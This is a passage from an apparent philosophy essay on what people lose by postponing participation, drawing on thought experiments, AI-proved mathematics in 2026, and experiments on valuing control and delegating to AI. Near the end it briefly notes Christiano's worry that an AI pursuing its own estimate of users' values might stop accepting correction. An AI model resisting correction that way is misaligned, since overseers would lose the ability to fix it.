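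A person who finds a good replacement may also have reason to regret the years she went without. Lang explains in *What Does Ivan Ilyich Need To Be Rescued From?* that the philosopher Frances Kamm makes this point about immortality. Someone who lived forever could always count on the future to make up for a life she was wasting, but Kamm denies that her motto should be "So what if it is a waste, if it will last forever". How worthwhile a life is now must depend on more than what the person living it could do later.

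Kamm's argument doesn't show that people should never give up good years for better ones. A person who endures one dull year to get ten good ones may be choosing well. But the dull year is still a loss, and the later years have to be good enough to justify it. Someone who defends waiting by promising people an immense future would still have to count what those people went without in the meantime.

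### Suspending a whole life

A person might be able to save her hours for later, but only while unconscious. If doctors could keep Ruth and Daniel asleep for a century without letting them age, both would wake with ten summers of good health left, and Ruth could build her boat while Daniel went sailing.

Kamm invented a character, Limbo Man, who would choose something like this. According to the review of *Almost Over* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he can either live for one more year and then die, or spend a hundred years in a coma, wake up, and die a year later. Both options give him one good year, but he prefers the coma because he wants to put off the end of his existence for as long as possible.

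Limbo Man is unlikely to value the coma for itself. Nagel (1970) observed in *Death* that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and immediately falling into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking. The coma attracts Limbo Man only because he will wake from it, so his conscious life is not yet over.

Lang notes that Kamm separates the fear of losing future goods from the fear of extinction. Limbo Man seems to be motivated by the fear of extinction, because the coma adds nothing to the goods he will enjoy. *Kamm on the disvalue of death* (2015), a response to Kamm in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, holds that death is bad entirely because of the future life a person loses. If that is right, a century's delay has no value for Limbo Man unless it changes the year that follows.

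The delay might make that year worse. The reviewer of *Almost Over* objects that Limbo Man would do better to live his last year now, in familiar circumstances, than later among strangers in a world he didn't understand. The reviewer then imagines that everything on Earth stops for a century too. Limbo Man would wake to exactly the year he could have had before, and no one could detect the delay. The reviewer thinks there is no reason to want this.

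Limbo Man could reply that he wants his existence to end later, whether or not he notices. But if he would accept another century on the same terms each time, he will never wake, just as the owner of the EverBetter Wine never drinks it. He will be in a permanent coma, which Nagel's readers consider no better than death.

The stopped Earth is more useful as an example of perfect storage. Everything a person had before the pause would still be there afterwards, including her mother and her half-built boat. Someone who sleeps through an ordinary century loses things because the rest of the world carries on.

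Christiano thought storing people for later revival would work but would make most of them very unhappy. If everyone slept at the same time, the result would be closer to the stopped Earth than to Limbo Man's coma.

| Good | If one person sleeps for a century | If everyone sleeps for a century |
|---|---|---|
| Her remaining years of conscious life | Kept | Kept |
| Her mother's company | Lost | Kept |
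| Seeing her daughter grow up | Lost | Kept |
| A garden she has planted | Kept if other people tend it | Lost unless machines tend it |
| Better knowledge of what is worth wanting | She can learn what others found out | People find out nothing |

If storage is safe and stops ageing completely, as the first three rows assume, storing everyone saves even a childhood, since a girl who falls asleep at five wakes up at five and her parents are no older. It also saves the company of people who are about to die, because their families have as much time left with them as before. Storage protects these goods far better than ordinary saving does.

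The last two rows have the opposite result because gardens and knowledge need someone to keep working on them. Machines could look after a garden, but knowledge of what is worth wanting is a bigger problem for the plan. Flexible influence is worth keeping mainly if people learn how to use it better, and people who sleep through the accumulation period will wake with more resources but the same opinions about what to do with them.

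They could ask some volunteers to stay awake and think. But the volunteers would age and die while their sleeping friends and children did not, so they would lose the goods in the second and third rows. The volunteers might take turns, each spending two years awake before sleeping again. A married couple could stay together by taking the same turn. This would be harder for a whole village, because neighbours on different turns would seldom see each other, and those who served more turns would age more than the rest.

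People might be unhappy even with safe storage. They might not believe that it was safe, or they might distrust whoever was in charge while they slept. A perfect record of waking people up would remove the first worry but not the second. Some people would object more simply that they were in the middle of their lives and nobody had asked them. If the pause were perfect, they would not have missed an evening with their friends, but they could still complain that someone had put them to sleep without their consent.

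## Taking part at a particular time

A woman who sleeps through an ordinary century misses every election in it. Even if her party wins them all, she has had no part in choosing the governments she wanted.

Economists had long wondered why anyone votes in a large election, when a single vote hardly ever changes the result. Sen suggested in *Rational Fools* (1977) that voters may just want to record what they prefer, without calculating expected benefits. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he argued that taking part in political life is valuable in itself, so keeping someone out of it deprives her of something even if the government treats her well.

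The result alone gives most people very little reason to vote. Suppose that *N* other people vote, each as likely to choose one candidate as the other. The chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is then about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$. With a million voters this is roughly 1 in 1,250. If each of them has a 51% chance of choosing the favourite, it falls to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. (Real voters influence one another and nobody knows the percentages in advance, so the true chance usually lies somewhere between these figures.)

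A person who votes only to affect the result should also be willing to trade her vote. Suppose the electoral office offers her two votes at the next election if she stays at home for this one. If the next election is as important and as close, she should accept, because two votes are about twice as likely to change the result. Someone who wants a part in both decisions would refuse, because extra votes next time would not give her a part in this year's choice.

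In April 1994, South Africans of every race voted together in a general election for the first time, many of them after queuing for hours. Almost everyone expected the African National Congress to win. A woman of eighty who was too ill to vote could help the same party win again in 1999, if she lived that long, but she would have no second chance to take part in the election that ended white minority rule.

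Most elections are less momentous. A man who votes in every parish council election because he thinks citizens should may not care much about missing one. He can't get that vote back, just as he couldn't get back a missed yearly holiday, but it was one of many chances to take part.

### Practices, achievements and life stories

Philosophers have explained the value of taking part in different ways, and their explanations disagree about what a person loses by waiting.

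In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who has no interest in it. The teacher gives him sweets for playing, and more if he wins. As long as the child wants only sweets, he has good reason to cheat whenever he can. But he may come to want things that chess itself offers, such as its particular kind of analysis and strategic imagination, and he can't get those by cheating. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to a practice, and he defines a practice as an established cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Money, power and status are external goods, because there are always other ways to get them.

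During an accumulation period, people gather mostly external goods, which can be stored. They enjoy the internal goods of a practice only while taking part in it, and usually only after a long apprenticeship. A woman can take up chess at forty instead of twenty if there are still players to learn from. If a whole society gave up chess for two centuries, its successors could revive the game from books, but they would have no teachers. MacIntyre thinks that practitioners change the aims of a practice as they develop it, so the revived game might also be rather different.

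On Gwen Bradford's theory in *Achievement* (2015), a person seems to lose less by waiting. Bradford holds that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the person competently causes. A task is difficult if it takes enough intense effort, so the same climb may be an achievement for one person and too easy to be one for another. To cause the product competently, the person must understand well enough how her actions bring it about. Someone who starts a complicated machine by pressing buttons at random has not achieved much. The product need not be worth anything, because much of the value lies in exercising one's will and reason. A person who wants only that exercise can get it from any sufficiently difficult task, so she can wait as long as she keeps her abilities.

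Timing can still matter on this theory, depending on how we describe the product. Suppose two people independently prove the same theorem a year apart. Both have produced a proof, but if the product is people coming to know that the theorem is true, only the first person produced it.

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman imagines a person who spends ten years in an unhappy marriage and then has many happy years. In one version of the life, the couple learn from their troubles and save the marriage. In the other, they divorce and the happy years come with somebody else. Each year may be as good in one version as in the other, but Velleman thinks many people would prefer the life in which the bad years contributed to the later happiness. On this view, the value of a period depends partly on its place in the story of the whole life.

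On this view, the date of an event matters less than how it relates to the rest of the person's life. Delay can even improve a story, as when two brothers reconcile after decades. But the event has to happen while the person is alive to take part. Susan B. Anthony campaigned for women's suffrage for half a century and was arrested for voting in 1872. She died in 1906, fourteen years before the United States Constitution guaranteed women the vote. A lawful vote for president would have meant more in her life than in that of a young woman who had never thought about suffrage. Not everybody sees a life as a story, and Galen Strawson argued in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that nobody has to. People who agree with him have less to lose from such bad timing.

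### Being the first to prove a theorem

All three accounts apply to mathematicians, many of whom have recently had to ask what is left for them once a machine has proved their theorem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, written by an AI model it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription service.

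Mathematicians have not independently checked many of these results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day because they contained errors. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Someone still has to confirm that the Lean code states the same theorem as the paper. Johan Commelin, who directs a library of such proofs, said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some of the code appeared to prove less than the papers claimed, though he had not confirmed this himself. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but with some errors,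 a few of them possibly serious.

Two of the manuscripts claim to prove the Haldane conjecture, a problem in physics. Hal Tasaki of Gakushuin University had worked on it for nearly forty years, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. If the proofs are right, how much someone in his position has lost depends on whether they wanted to prove the conjecture first, to understand it or to do the work of finding a proof.

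Once someone has correctly proved a result, no one else can be the first to prove it. Whether a person was first is a historical fact, and they can be wrong about it. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a young mathematics student, announced that he and a friend had used AI to solve a problem left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. During those hours, Barreto may have felt exactly what a first discoverer feels, even though he was not the first to solve the problem.

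Until somebody finds the error in an incorrect manuscript, other people can't tell whether the problem is still open, and they may give up on it. The manuscript doesn't take priority from anyone, but with hundreds of unchecked claims published at once, a mathematician could lose the chance to be first by believing a proof that later turned out to be wrong.

Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time, anticipated some of this. In 2024 he took six months off to finish several projects while he could still do better than the machines. He told Quanta Magazine that he had thought, "I want them to be mine, now is the time". Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had less warning. They were close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, when OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two problems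 of this rank. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran some 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and announced a solution on 8 September. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, but the company denies using their prompts or proofs.

The chance to be the first to solve a problem doesn't disappear just because time passes. If all mathematicians and their machines stopped work for a century, every open problem would still be open, although most of today's mathematicians would be dead. But people who use AI to gather influence would be unlikely to leave it idle, and when it settles a useful question for them, anyone else working on that question loses the chance to settle it first.

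People can still come to understand a proof, whoever found it, though it may take them a long time. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. A group led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the proof's Lean code does not correspond to the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. If he is right, anyone working through the paper is studying a different proof from the one the computer checked.

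People can also make a machine's proof easier to follow. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in a plane. A companion paper by nine mathematicians then gave a streamlined human version of the proof, and others improved the result within weeks. A mathematician who mainly wants to know *why* something is true may be better off. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him technical difficulties in his own work, according to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's account of a Financial Times report. He added that he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof.

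A mathematician can leave the manuscript of a proof unread and keep looking for her own, and on Bradford's theory she may achieve nearly as much. But the search is easier now that she knows a proof exists, or at least that someone claims to have one. Most experts had believed that Erdős's conjecture about distances was true, so anyone who looks for a counterexample today has a large advantage over anyone who looked in 2025. She is also now finding out whether she could have found the proof herself, rather than trying to answer a question that nobody could answer.

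Some people mind this more than others. Van Doorn says that AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is, and that he is still having fun. He compares himself to someone who plays the piano because he likes playing and wouldn't hire a machine to do it for him. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". The piano comparison works for the value of doing the work oneself, but not for the value of being first to prove a result, since pianists don't expect to be the first to play a piece like the *Moonlight Sonata*.

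### Why people might keep understanding and direction

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that people should keep doing some parts of research even if machines do them better. They grant that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people should use its answers, but somebody would still have to decide what to ask and what the answers mean, and nobody could continue the research without the oracle.

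In their view, science exists partly to give communities of people a lasting understanding of the world that serves human aims. A community understands a result if its members can explain it, criticise it, and keep the skills to continue the work without any particular AI system. Scientists may therefore hand a task to AI only if the community keeps these abilities. Humans who can be held accountable for their judgements should continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for people.

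They give three reasons. First, understanding is worth having for itself. Second, it lets people notice and correct mistakes, including those made by the systems they rely on. Third, a society that can't understand or contest what it depends on doesn't really govern itself. They accept that the second reason would matter less if people could verify that AI shared their aims, while the other two would matter just as much. That makes sense, since correcting mistakes matters only for its effects.

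Heidari and Mohseni would let people use discoveries by AI before fully understanding them, just as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. They want scientists to label such findings as verified but not understood, and to study first those whose failure would do the most harm. But someone has to keep training people who could understand the findings, because people will be able to read a proof after a century in an archive only if teachers have kept passing on the skill.

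Choosing a direction is harder to hand over to an AI. They argue that even if an AI could predict the winner of an election with certainty, announcing the name would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The analogy works only for people who already agree with Sen that voting matters apart from its result.

Their principle also protects communities rather than individuals. If mathematicians in 2200 understand their subject and choose their own questions, the principle is satisfied, even if nobody alive today took part. This is a good argument against leaving science to machines permanently, but it gives no reason why Tasaki, or anyone else in particular, should take part now.

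### Whether people only want credit

A sceptic may suspect that people who insist on taking part mostly want prestige. The suspicion has some merit when they want to be first. The first proof of a famous theorem can bring a job, a place in the textbooks and, for a few problems, a million dollars. These are external goods in MacIntyre's sense, and a mathematician who wanted only these could get them equally well from some other success.

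To test whether a mathematician wants prestige, suppose she can either prove a theorem first without anyone ever finding out, or prove it second and have everyone believe she was first. If she wants prestige, she should prefer the false credit. Many people would probably hesitate, and some would be ashamed to accept it. Real cases are less clear. Van Doorn's salary doesn't depend on his theorems, but he may still enjoy the respect of others who work on them. Buckmaster says that OpenAI offered to name him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for its rival Anthropic. He published separately instead. If his account is right, he wanted more than his name on the solution, although loyalty to Alpöge would explain his choice just as well as a wish to have done the work himself.

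So prestige probably accounts for much, but not all, of what people want from being first. The loss of prestige is also the easiest part to repair. Universities could give as much credit for explaining a machine's proof as they used to give for finding a proof, and Heidari and Mohseni recommend that institutions reward such work.

Prestige explains much less about voting, because a secret ballot doesn't bring fame. Habit is a likelier explanation. Suppose officials tell a habitual voter that they lost her ballot paper before the count, and that the result would have been the same with it. If voting was only a habit for her, she has lost nothing, because she still went to the polling station. If she is upset, she presumably wanted her vote to be counted with the others. She could have this wish even if it began as a habit her parents taught her, just as MacIntyre's child may love chess even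 though he began by playing for sweets.

### Whether there will always be other occasions

Another objection is that people who miss one chance to take part will get others, since there will be more elections and more theorems. Mathematics offers some support for this. The 722 manuscripts left unsolved thousands of the problems that OpenAI tried, according to Infobae. Machines' results have also given people new things to do. Four mathematicians disproved a version of another Erdős conjecture using techniques related to those in OpenAI's work on distances. Van Doorn used to struggle alone in his room, and now people write to ask him to join them. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and machines do most of the technical work, according to an IEEE Spectrum interview reported by Willison (2026).

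For someone who enjoys doing mathematics with other people, later occasions may be as good as earlier ones, or better. The objection also holds for the man who votes because citizens should turn out, as long as there are still elections to vote in and he doesn't mind having missed one.

It fails for people who care about a particular event. The woman who was too ill to vote in 1994 wanted to vote in that election, not just any election. A health worker who spent thirty years fighting malaria in her own country could join a campaign against another disease after somebody else had finished the job. She might do a great deal of good there, but she would not be completing the work she had started. Nor does it help a person if the future holds a thousand times as many elections after her death, because she cannot vote in any of them.

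People also need to have something left to do when new occasions arise. If machines could settle each new question as soon as someone asked it, a person would never have time to prove a theorem first, even if there were always new ones. The average of three hours per published result suggests how quickly machines could settle some problems, but it excludes the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

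A society that valued such occasions could set some aside, for instance by agreeing on a list of problems that only people may work on. Everyone would have to respect the list, because a single company could solve one of the problems in an afternoon. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing that others had already solved the problem, which suggests that such restraint would be difficult. The people working on the reserved problems would also know that a machine could perhaps have solved them already. This would spoil the work for some, as a cable car to the summit can spoil a climb. Others might not mind, just as people still enter chess tournaments almost thirty years after a computer beat the world champion.

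## Evidence that people value how things are decided and done

Economists study whether people value control by making them choose between control and money. These choices are better evidence than a climber's answer when asked whether a cable car to the summit would spoil her climb, because she gives up nothing by answering either way. But someone who insists on deciding for herself may simply expect to decide better than anyone else would, which is a reason based on the outcome. An experiment has to rule this out before it can provide much evidence about process-based values.

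### The price of deciding for oneself

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ruled it out by having people value the same gambles twice, once with a decision attached and once without. Their participants, students in Zurich, played in pairs. One player, the principal, began with the right to choose a project for both of them. Whoever made the choice also decided how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success likelier. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

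1. The principal says which project and how much effort she will choose if she keeps control. This amounts to a gamble, say a 60% chance of winning 100.
2. She also names the least effort the other player must put in before she will let him choose. He decides without seeing her figure. If his effort reaches her minimum, his choice counts, and otherwise hers does. She can't make him work harder by asking for more, so her best answer is the point at which she would be equally happy either way. Suppose that at this point handing over the choice would give her a 70% chance of winning 100.
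3. Later she sees both gambles again as plain lotteries, with nothing left for anyone to decide. For each one she names the smallest certain sum she would accept instead.
4. If she cares only about what she wins, the two sums should be equal, because she treated the gambles as equally good in step 2. If she asks for 55 in place of the first and 64 in place of the second, the right to decide must have been worth 9 to her.

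The method works for both cautious and reckless people because each person's attitude to risk affects both sums. It also accounts for the other player choosing a project that suits him better, since the second gamble already includes whatever she would lose from that choice.

On average, participants valued the gamble they would have got by handing over the choice 16.7% more than the one they got by keeping it. So most of them gave up something to decide for themselves. They gave up more when the stakes were higher, although even the higher stakes were small sums. The main weakness is in the second step, because a participant who treated her minimum as a demand in a negotiation, and so asked for more than she needed, would look like someone who valued control.

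Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, gave participants a simpler choice. They could bet on themselves answering a quiz question correctly or on a partner answering a different one. They had already estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, people who wanted only money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. Overconfidence can't explain this gap, because the estimates already included any overconfidence. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings from the bets in order to bet on herself.

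In an earlier version of the study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) tested 108 people, mostly students at the University of Delaware, with a prize of $20 for a winning bet. On average, participants were willing to pay between $0.62 and $1.19 for control, depending on how one estimates it. Of the 83 who had a chance to pay to keep control, only 26 ever did, and a smaller number sometimes paid to avoid it. When one answer's chance of being right seemed more than 20 percentage points higher than the other's, almost everyone bet on that answer.

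They may also have been avoiding vague odds. People know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and many dislike betting on chances they can't judge. The researchers therefore gave some participants more information about their partners, including test scores and how often earlier participants had solved the question. Among those given the most information, the excess of bets on oneself fell to 0.4 percentage points. But the average price individuals would pay didn't fall, and Owens and colleagues concluded that the wish for control was separate from the dislike of vague odds. That conclusion is uncertain because only 26 people took part in the version with the most information.

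Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) repeated the experiment with a different task and again found that people preferred to rely on their own solutions, so the result isn't peculiar to quizzes. But all these participants were betting on their own performance, which is only one kind of control. Someone who likes being paid for her own answers might not want to choose her town's constitution.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran experiments in France and Japan to test why people want control. They separated three motives: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and only self-reliance had a significant effect.

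This matters for a plan in which AI systems do most of the work. An obedient machine might suit people very well if they only wanted to be free of other people's interference, but it could still take away something they value if they want what happens to depend on their own actions. However, the experiments concerned small decisions between strangers, and independence may matter far more to people whose government interferes with them.

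### Being able to vote

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Switzerland, whose 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can call a referendum or change a law by popular vote. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared the strength of these rights in each canton with residents' reported satisfaction with their lives, using a survey of more than 6,000 people conducted in the early 1990s.

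Citizens reported more satisfaction in Swiss cantons with stronger direct-democratic rights. In *Beyond Outcomes* (2005), Frey and Stutzer reported that this association was roughly three times as strong for citizens as for foreign residents, who can't vote, with a few local exceptions. If the association came only from better policies, such as better schools or lower taxes, it should be about equally strong for both groups, because they use the same schools and pay the same taxes. Frey and Stutzer attributed the difference to *procedural utility*, the satisfaction people get from how decisions are made, apart from what the decisions are.

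The comparison assumes that citizens and foreigners benefit equally from policy, which is doubtful. Citizens may well vote for policies that suit them. If they voted to spend generously on old people's homes and little on language classes, the results would please them even if they took no pleasure in voting. Foreigners may also have moved to a canton for work and judge their lives mainly by how that work is going.

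The link between direct democracy and satisfaction is uncertain. German-speaking cantons tend to have stronger popular rights than French-speaking ones, and people in different language regions may answer questions about happiness differently. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), Dorn, Fischer, Kirchgässner and Sousa-Poza used newer Swiss data and found no robust relationship after accounting for such cultural differences.

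Frey and Stutzer also measured rights, and many people with the right to vote do not use it. If having the right matters more than using it, a society could protect much of the value by keeping the right in force, even if most people left routine decisions to machines. That would strengthen the case for the plan, but it would not help the South African woman who had the right to vote in 1994 and was too ill to use it.

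### Plugging into the experience machine

In Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, people would lose much more than a vote. A user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and has whatever experiences she chose in advance, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. She doesn't know that they aren't real. Nozick expected people to refuse, partly because we want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them.

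Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In Dan Weijers's *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84% of the students who read a scenario close to Nozick's said so. But they may have refused because plugging in meant leaving the life they knew.

Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the situation. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in a machine and could now leave it. If they cared mainly about reality, most should have chosen to leave.

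About two dozen students read each version of the story. When the story gave no details of their real life, 46% chose to stay in the machine. When it said they would wake up as a rich artist in Monaco, 50% chose to stay, and when it said they would wake up in a high-security prison, 87% did. The prison result is easy to understand, since a person can value reality but value staying out of prison more. The Monaco result is harder to explain unless people are attached to the life they already have. But the groups were so small that the difference between 46% and 50% was only one student.

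Weijers then tried to remove the attachment to a familiar life. He told students about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had enjoyed the machine more. The stranger had to choose one for the rest of his life, so neither option would simply continue what he was used to. Students split almost evenly over which would be better for him. This suggests that attachment to the familiar life accounted for a good part of the 84%, but advising a stranger differs from choosing for oneself in other ways. Weijers also told students to ignore the effects on the man's family and on society, and to say what would be best for him. Someone can believe that a pleasant illusion would be best for her and still refuse it because she has promised to look after her sister.

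Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the technology instead. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), 29% of participants were willing to plug into a machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. People who take a pill can still get up and go to work, and a pill that improves their functioning may help them work better. The increase in acceptance is what we would expect if people wanted to go on acting in the world, although it could also mean that they mainly dislike tanks and electrodes.

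These studies make it unlikely that all 84% refused only out of concern for reality. But a substantial minority, and in some versions half, preferred reality even when the alternative was familiar or more pleasant.

It is harder to say how many of them hold process-based values. A health worker might refuse the machine because she wants malaria gone, and inside the machine it would only seem to be gone. That would be an outcome-based value, since it concerns the state of the world, and she might be delighted if a robot eradicated it. To learn whether she also wanted to take part, researchers would have to offer her a world in which malaria really disappeared while she was in the machine, which the standard scenarios don't include.

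### Letting an AI decide

Experiments on delegating to AI come closer to that offer, because an AI can produce a real result without the person doing the work. But they also introduce a new problem, because many people don't trust AI. A man who refuses to let a chatbot write his apology may want to apologise in his own words, or he may just expect the chatbot to write a bad one.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and built three AI advisers for each person. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured, for reasons the person shared. Another gave the same recommendation for other reasons, and the third used the person's values to argue for the opposite recommendation. After reading the advice on eight everyday dilemmas, participants said whether they would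 use any of the three advisers for new tasks.

Participants turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them. The tasks, which included answering an apology and screening job applicants, were the same either way. An adviser that matched their values was evidently not enough. But participants couldn't see what it would do in the new situation, and they couldn't take back its reply to a friend once it had acted, so distrust could explain the whole increase. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by refusing.

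Another finding from the same study suggests that participants wanted to make up their own minds. When they chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite course (40% of choices). Such an adviser is most useful to someone who intends to weigh its advice and then decide. Park and colleagues consider this possible but didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

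People may keep a decision from an AI because they distrust it or because they want to decide for themselves. Comparing their willingness to delegate to an AI with their willingness to delegate to another person helps separate these motives. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf made this comparison in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, using two laboratory experiments with real payments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. Participants delegated too few decisions to both the AI and the other person, even after learning that both performed better than they did.

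Participants were reluctant to use either the human or the AI, which suggests that they were partly reluctant to give up the decision itself, and did not merely distrust machines. But someone could accept that an expert does better on average and still think that her own case is an exception. To rule this out, an experiment would also have to record how well each participant expected the AI to do on each decision, as Owens and colleagues did with the quiz.

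In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let people try different degrees of control. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On a turn, one player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the others would accept or decline. Everybody played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An "Advisor" suggested trades, a "Coach" commented on trades the player had thought of, and a "Delegate" traded for the player. The same language model ran all three, and it traded better than people did.

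More players preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only in games with the Delegate. The Advisor's suggestions were good too, but players changed or ignored many of them and went back to trading much as people do without help.

The players seem to have given up a lot for control, though they may not have known it. Each of them tried the Delegate in only one game, which is too few to judge it by. Much of the benefit also went to other people. Players who weren't using the Delegate gained 21.6% more when someone else in their game was, while the evidence that using it made a player richer was only suggestive. Someone who preferred the Advisor may therefore have given up very little of her own money.

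People are usually more willing to use an AI when they can overrule it. In the pricing experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), between 45% and 86% of participants delegated to the algorithm, and significantly more did so when they could override it. This result is consistent with outcome-based values, because an override is useful to anyone who wants good prices and worries that the algorithm will make a mistake.

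An override that can hardly change the result would be more informative. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, tested something close to this. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could adjust them a lot or only slightly. If they had mainly wanted to correct errors, they should have found more room for adjustment more attractive. They seem to have wanted some part in the forecast, even a small one. A society could use this to satisfy people by letting them make minor changes to decisions that machines had already made. It is unclear whether people would still be satisfied once they realised how little their changes mattered.

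People also give reasons for refusing to delegate to AI that have nothing to do with mistakes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about handing over tasks at work and in everyday life. Their preferences depended on whether they trusted the AI and on whether they feared losing personal fulfilment. Many wanted the AI to do a large part of a task while they stayed involved or kept the final decision. The worry about fulfilment would remain even if the AI were perfect. But refusing in a survey takes little commitment, and someone who says she wouldn't let an AI plan her daughter's party may change her mind when she is short of time.

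There is less evidence about what people do when the decision matters. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) note that most studies of people seeking guidance from AI record intentions, willingness or self-reported use rather than observed reliance in consequential decisions. People might say they want to decide for themselves and then accept whatever the machine suggests because they are tired. This would be evidence about their habits, but it wouldn't prove they had never cared about deciding.

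### Larger stakes and longer reflection

The laboratory figures can serve as a rough illustration in the earlier example of the society that must choose between settling and preserving the planets. Committing now was worth 60 plus *d*, the value of a good that the society would lose by waiting, and waiting until it knew the right answer was worth 100. Suppose that *d* is the value of making the decision itself, and that people value this at 8% to 17% of what they expect to get, which covers the range from the quiz and the Zurich experiment. Then *d* is between about 5 and 10, far below the 40 needed for committing to match waiting. If one end were already 90% likely to be right, committing now would be worth 92 plus *d*, so *d* would need to be only 8. It would be between about 7 and 16, so the society might do better to commit.

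I would be wrong, however, to treat these percentages as constants of human nature.

The participants made decisions about quiz questions and small gambles, in which few people have much at stake beyond the money. A citizen might sell the right to answer a quiz question for a dollar but refuse to sell her vote for a thousand.

The gains in these experiments were also tiny compared with those expected from the plan. In the quiz experiment, people stopped choosing control once it lowered their chance of winning by more than about 20 percentage points. If they treated the choice of humanity's ends in the same way, they would accept a long wait in return for resources hundreds of times larger. But the quiz players would have received the extra money themselves, within the hour. None of these experiments tested whether people would give up their part in a decision for gains that go mostly to people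 not yet born, as people alive now would do in an accumulation period.

No participant gave up a unique chance, either, because someone who let her partner answer one question could bet on herself in the next round. To learn what people would accept in place of such a chance, researchers would have to study real cases, such as mathematicians deciding whether to use an AI on a problem they have worked on for years.

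Even a large and costly choice would show only what somebody wants now. Her preference on reflection, meaning what she would want after suitable thought and information, could be stronger or weaker. Owens and colleagues point out that we can easily call it a mistake when people lose money because they overrate themselves, but it isn't clear that we should when they lose it because they value control. Researchers could show participants what their choices had cost and ask whether they would choose the same way again. Some would probably take the money, and others might decide that control was worth a dollar.

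Asking people later might not give a more reliable answer. De Brigard's students were reluctant to leave a machine when they imagined they had always lived in it. People born a century into an accumulation period might be just as attached to a life in which nobody had yet chosen any ends, and might describe that attachment as their considered view.

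## Whether the choice of ends can be postponed

Gathering influence before choosing ends protects at least one process-based value, because it leaves the choice to people. An AI could instead estimate what its users value and pursue that without asking them again. If the estimate were right, someone who cares only about the final state would have no objection. Christiano considers this design much worse than one in which the AI gets its user into a good position and then asks, mainly because an AI acting on its own estimate might stop accepting correction. People who want a part in deciding what their civilisation is for have a further reason to favour the design he prefers, because a person still makes that decision.

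People who plan to gather resources now and choose their ends later may not be able to postpone the choice without changing it. They may make part of it without noticing while gathering resources, and whoever makes the rest may want different things than they did.

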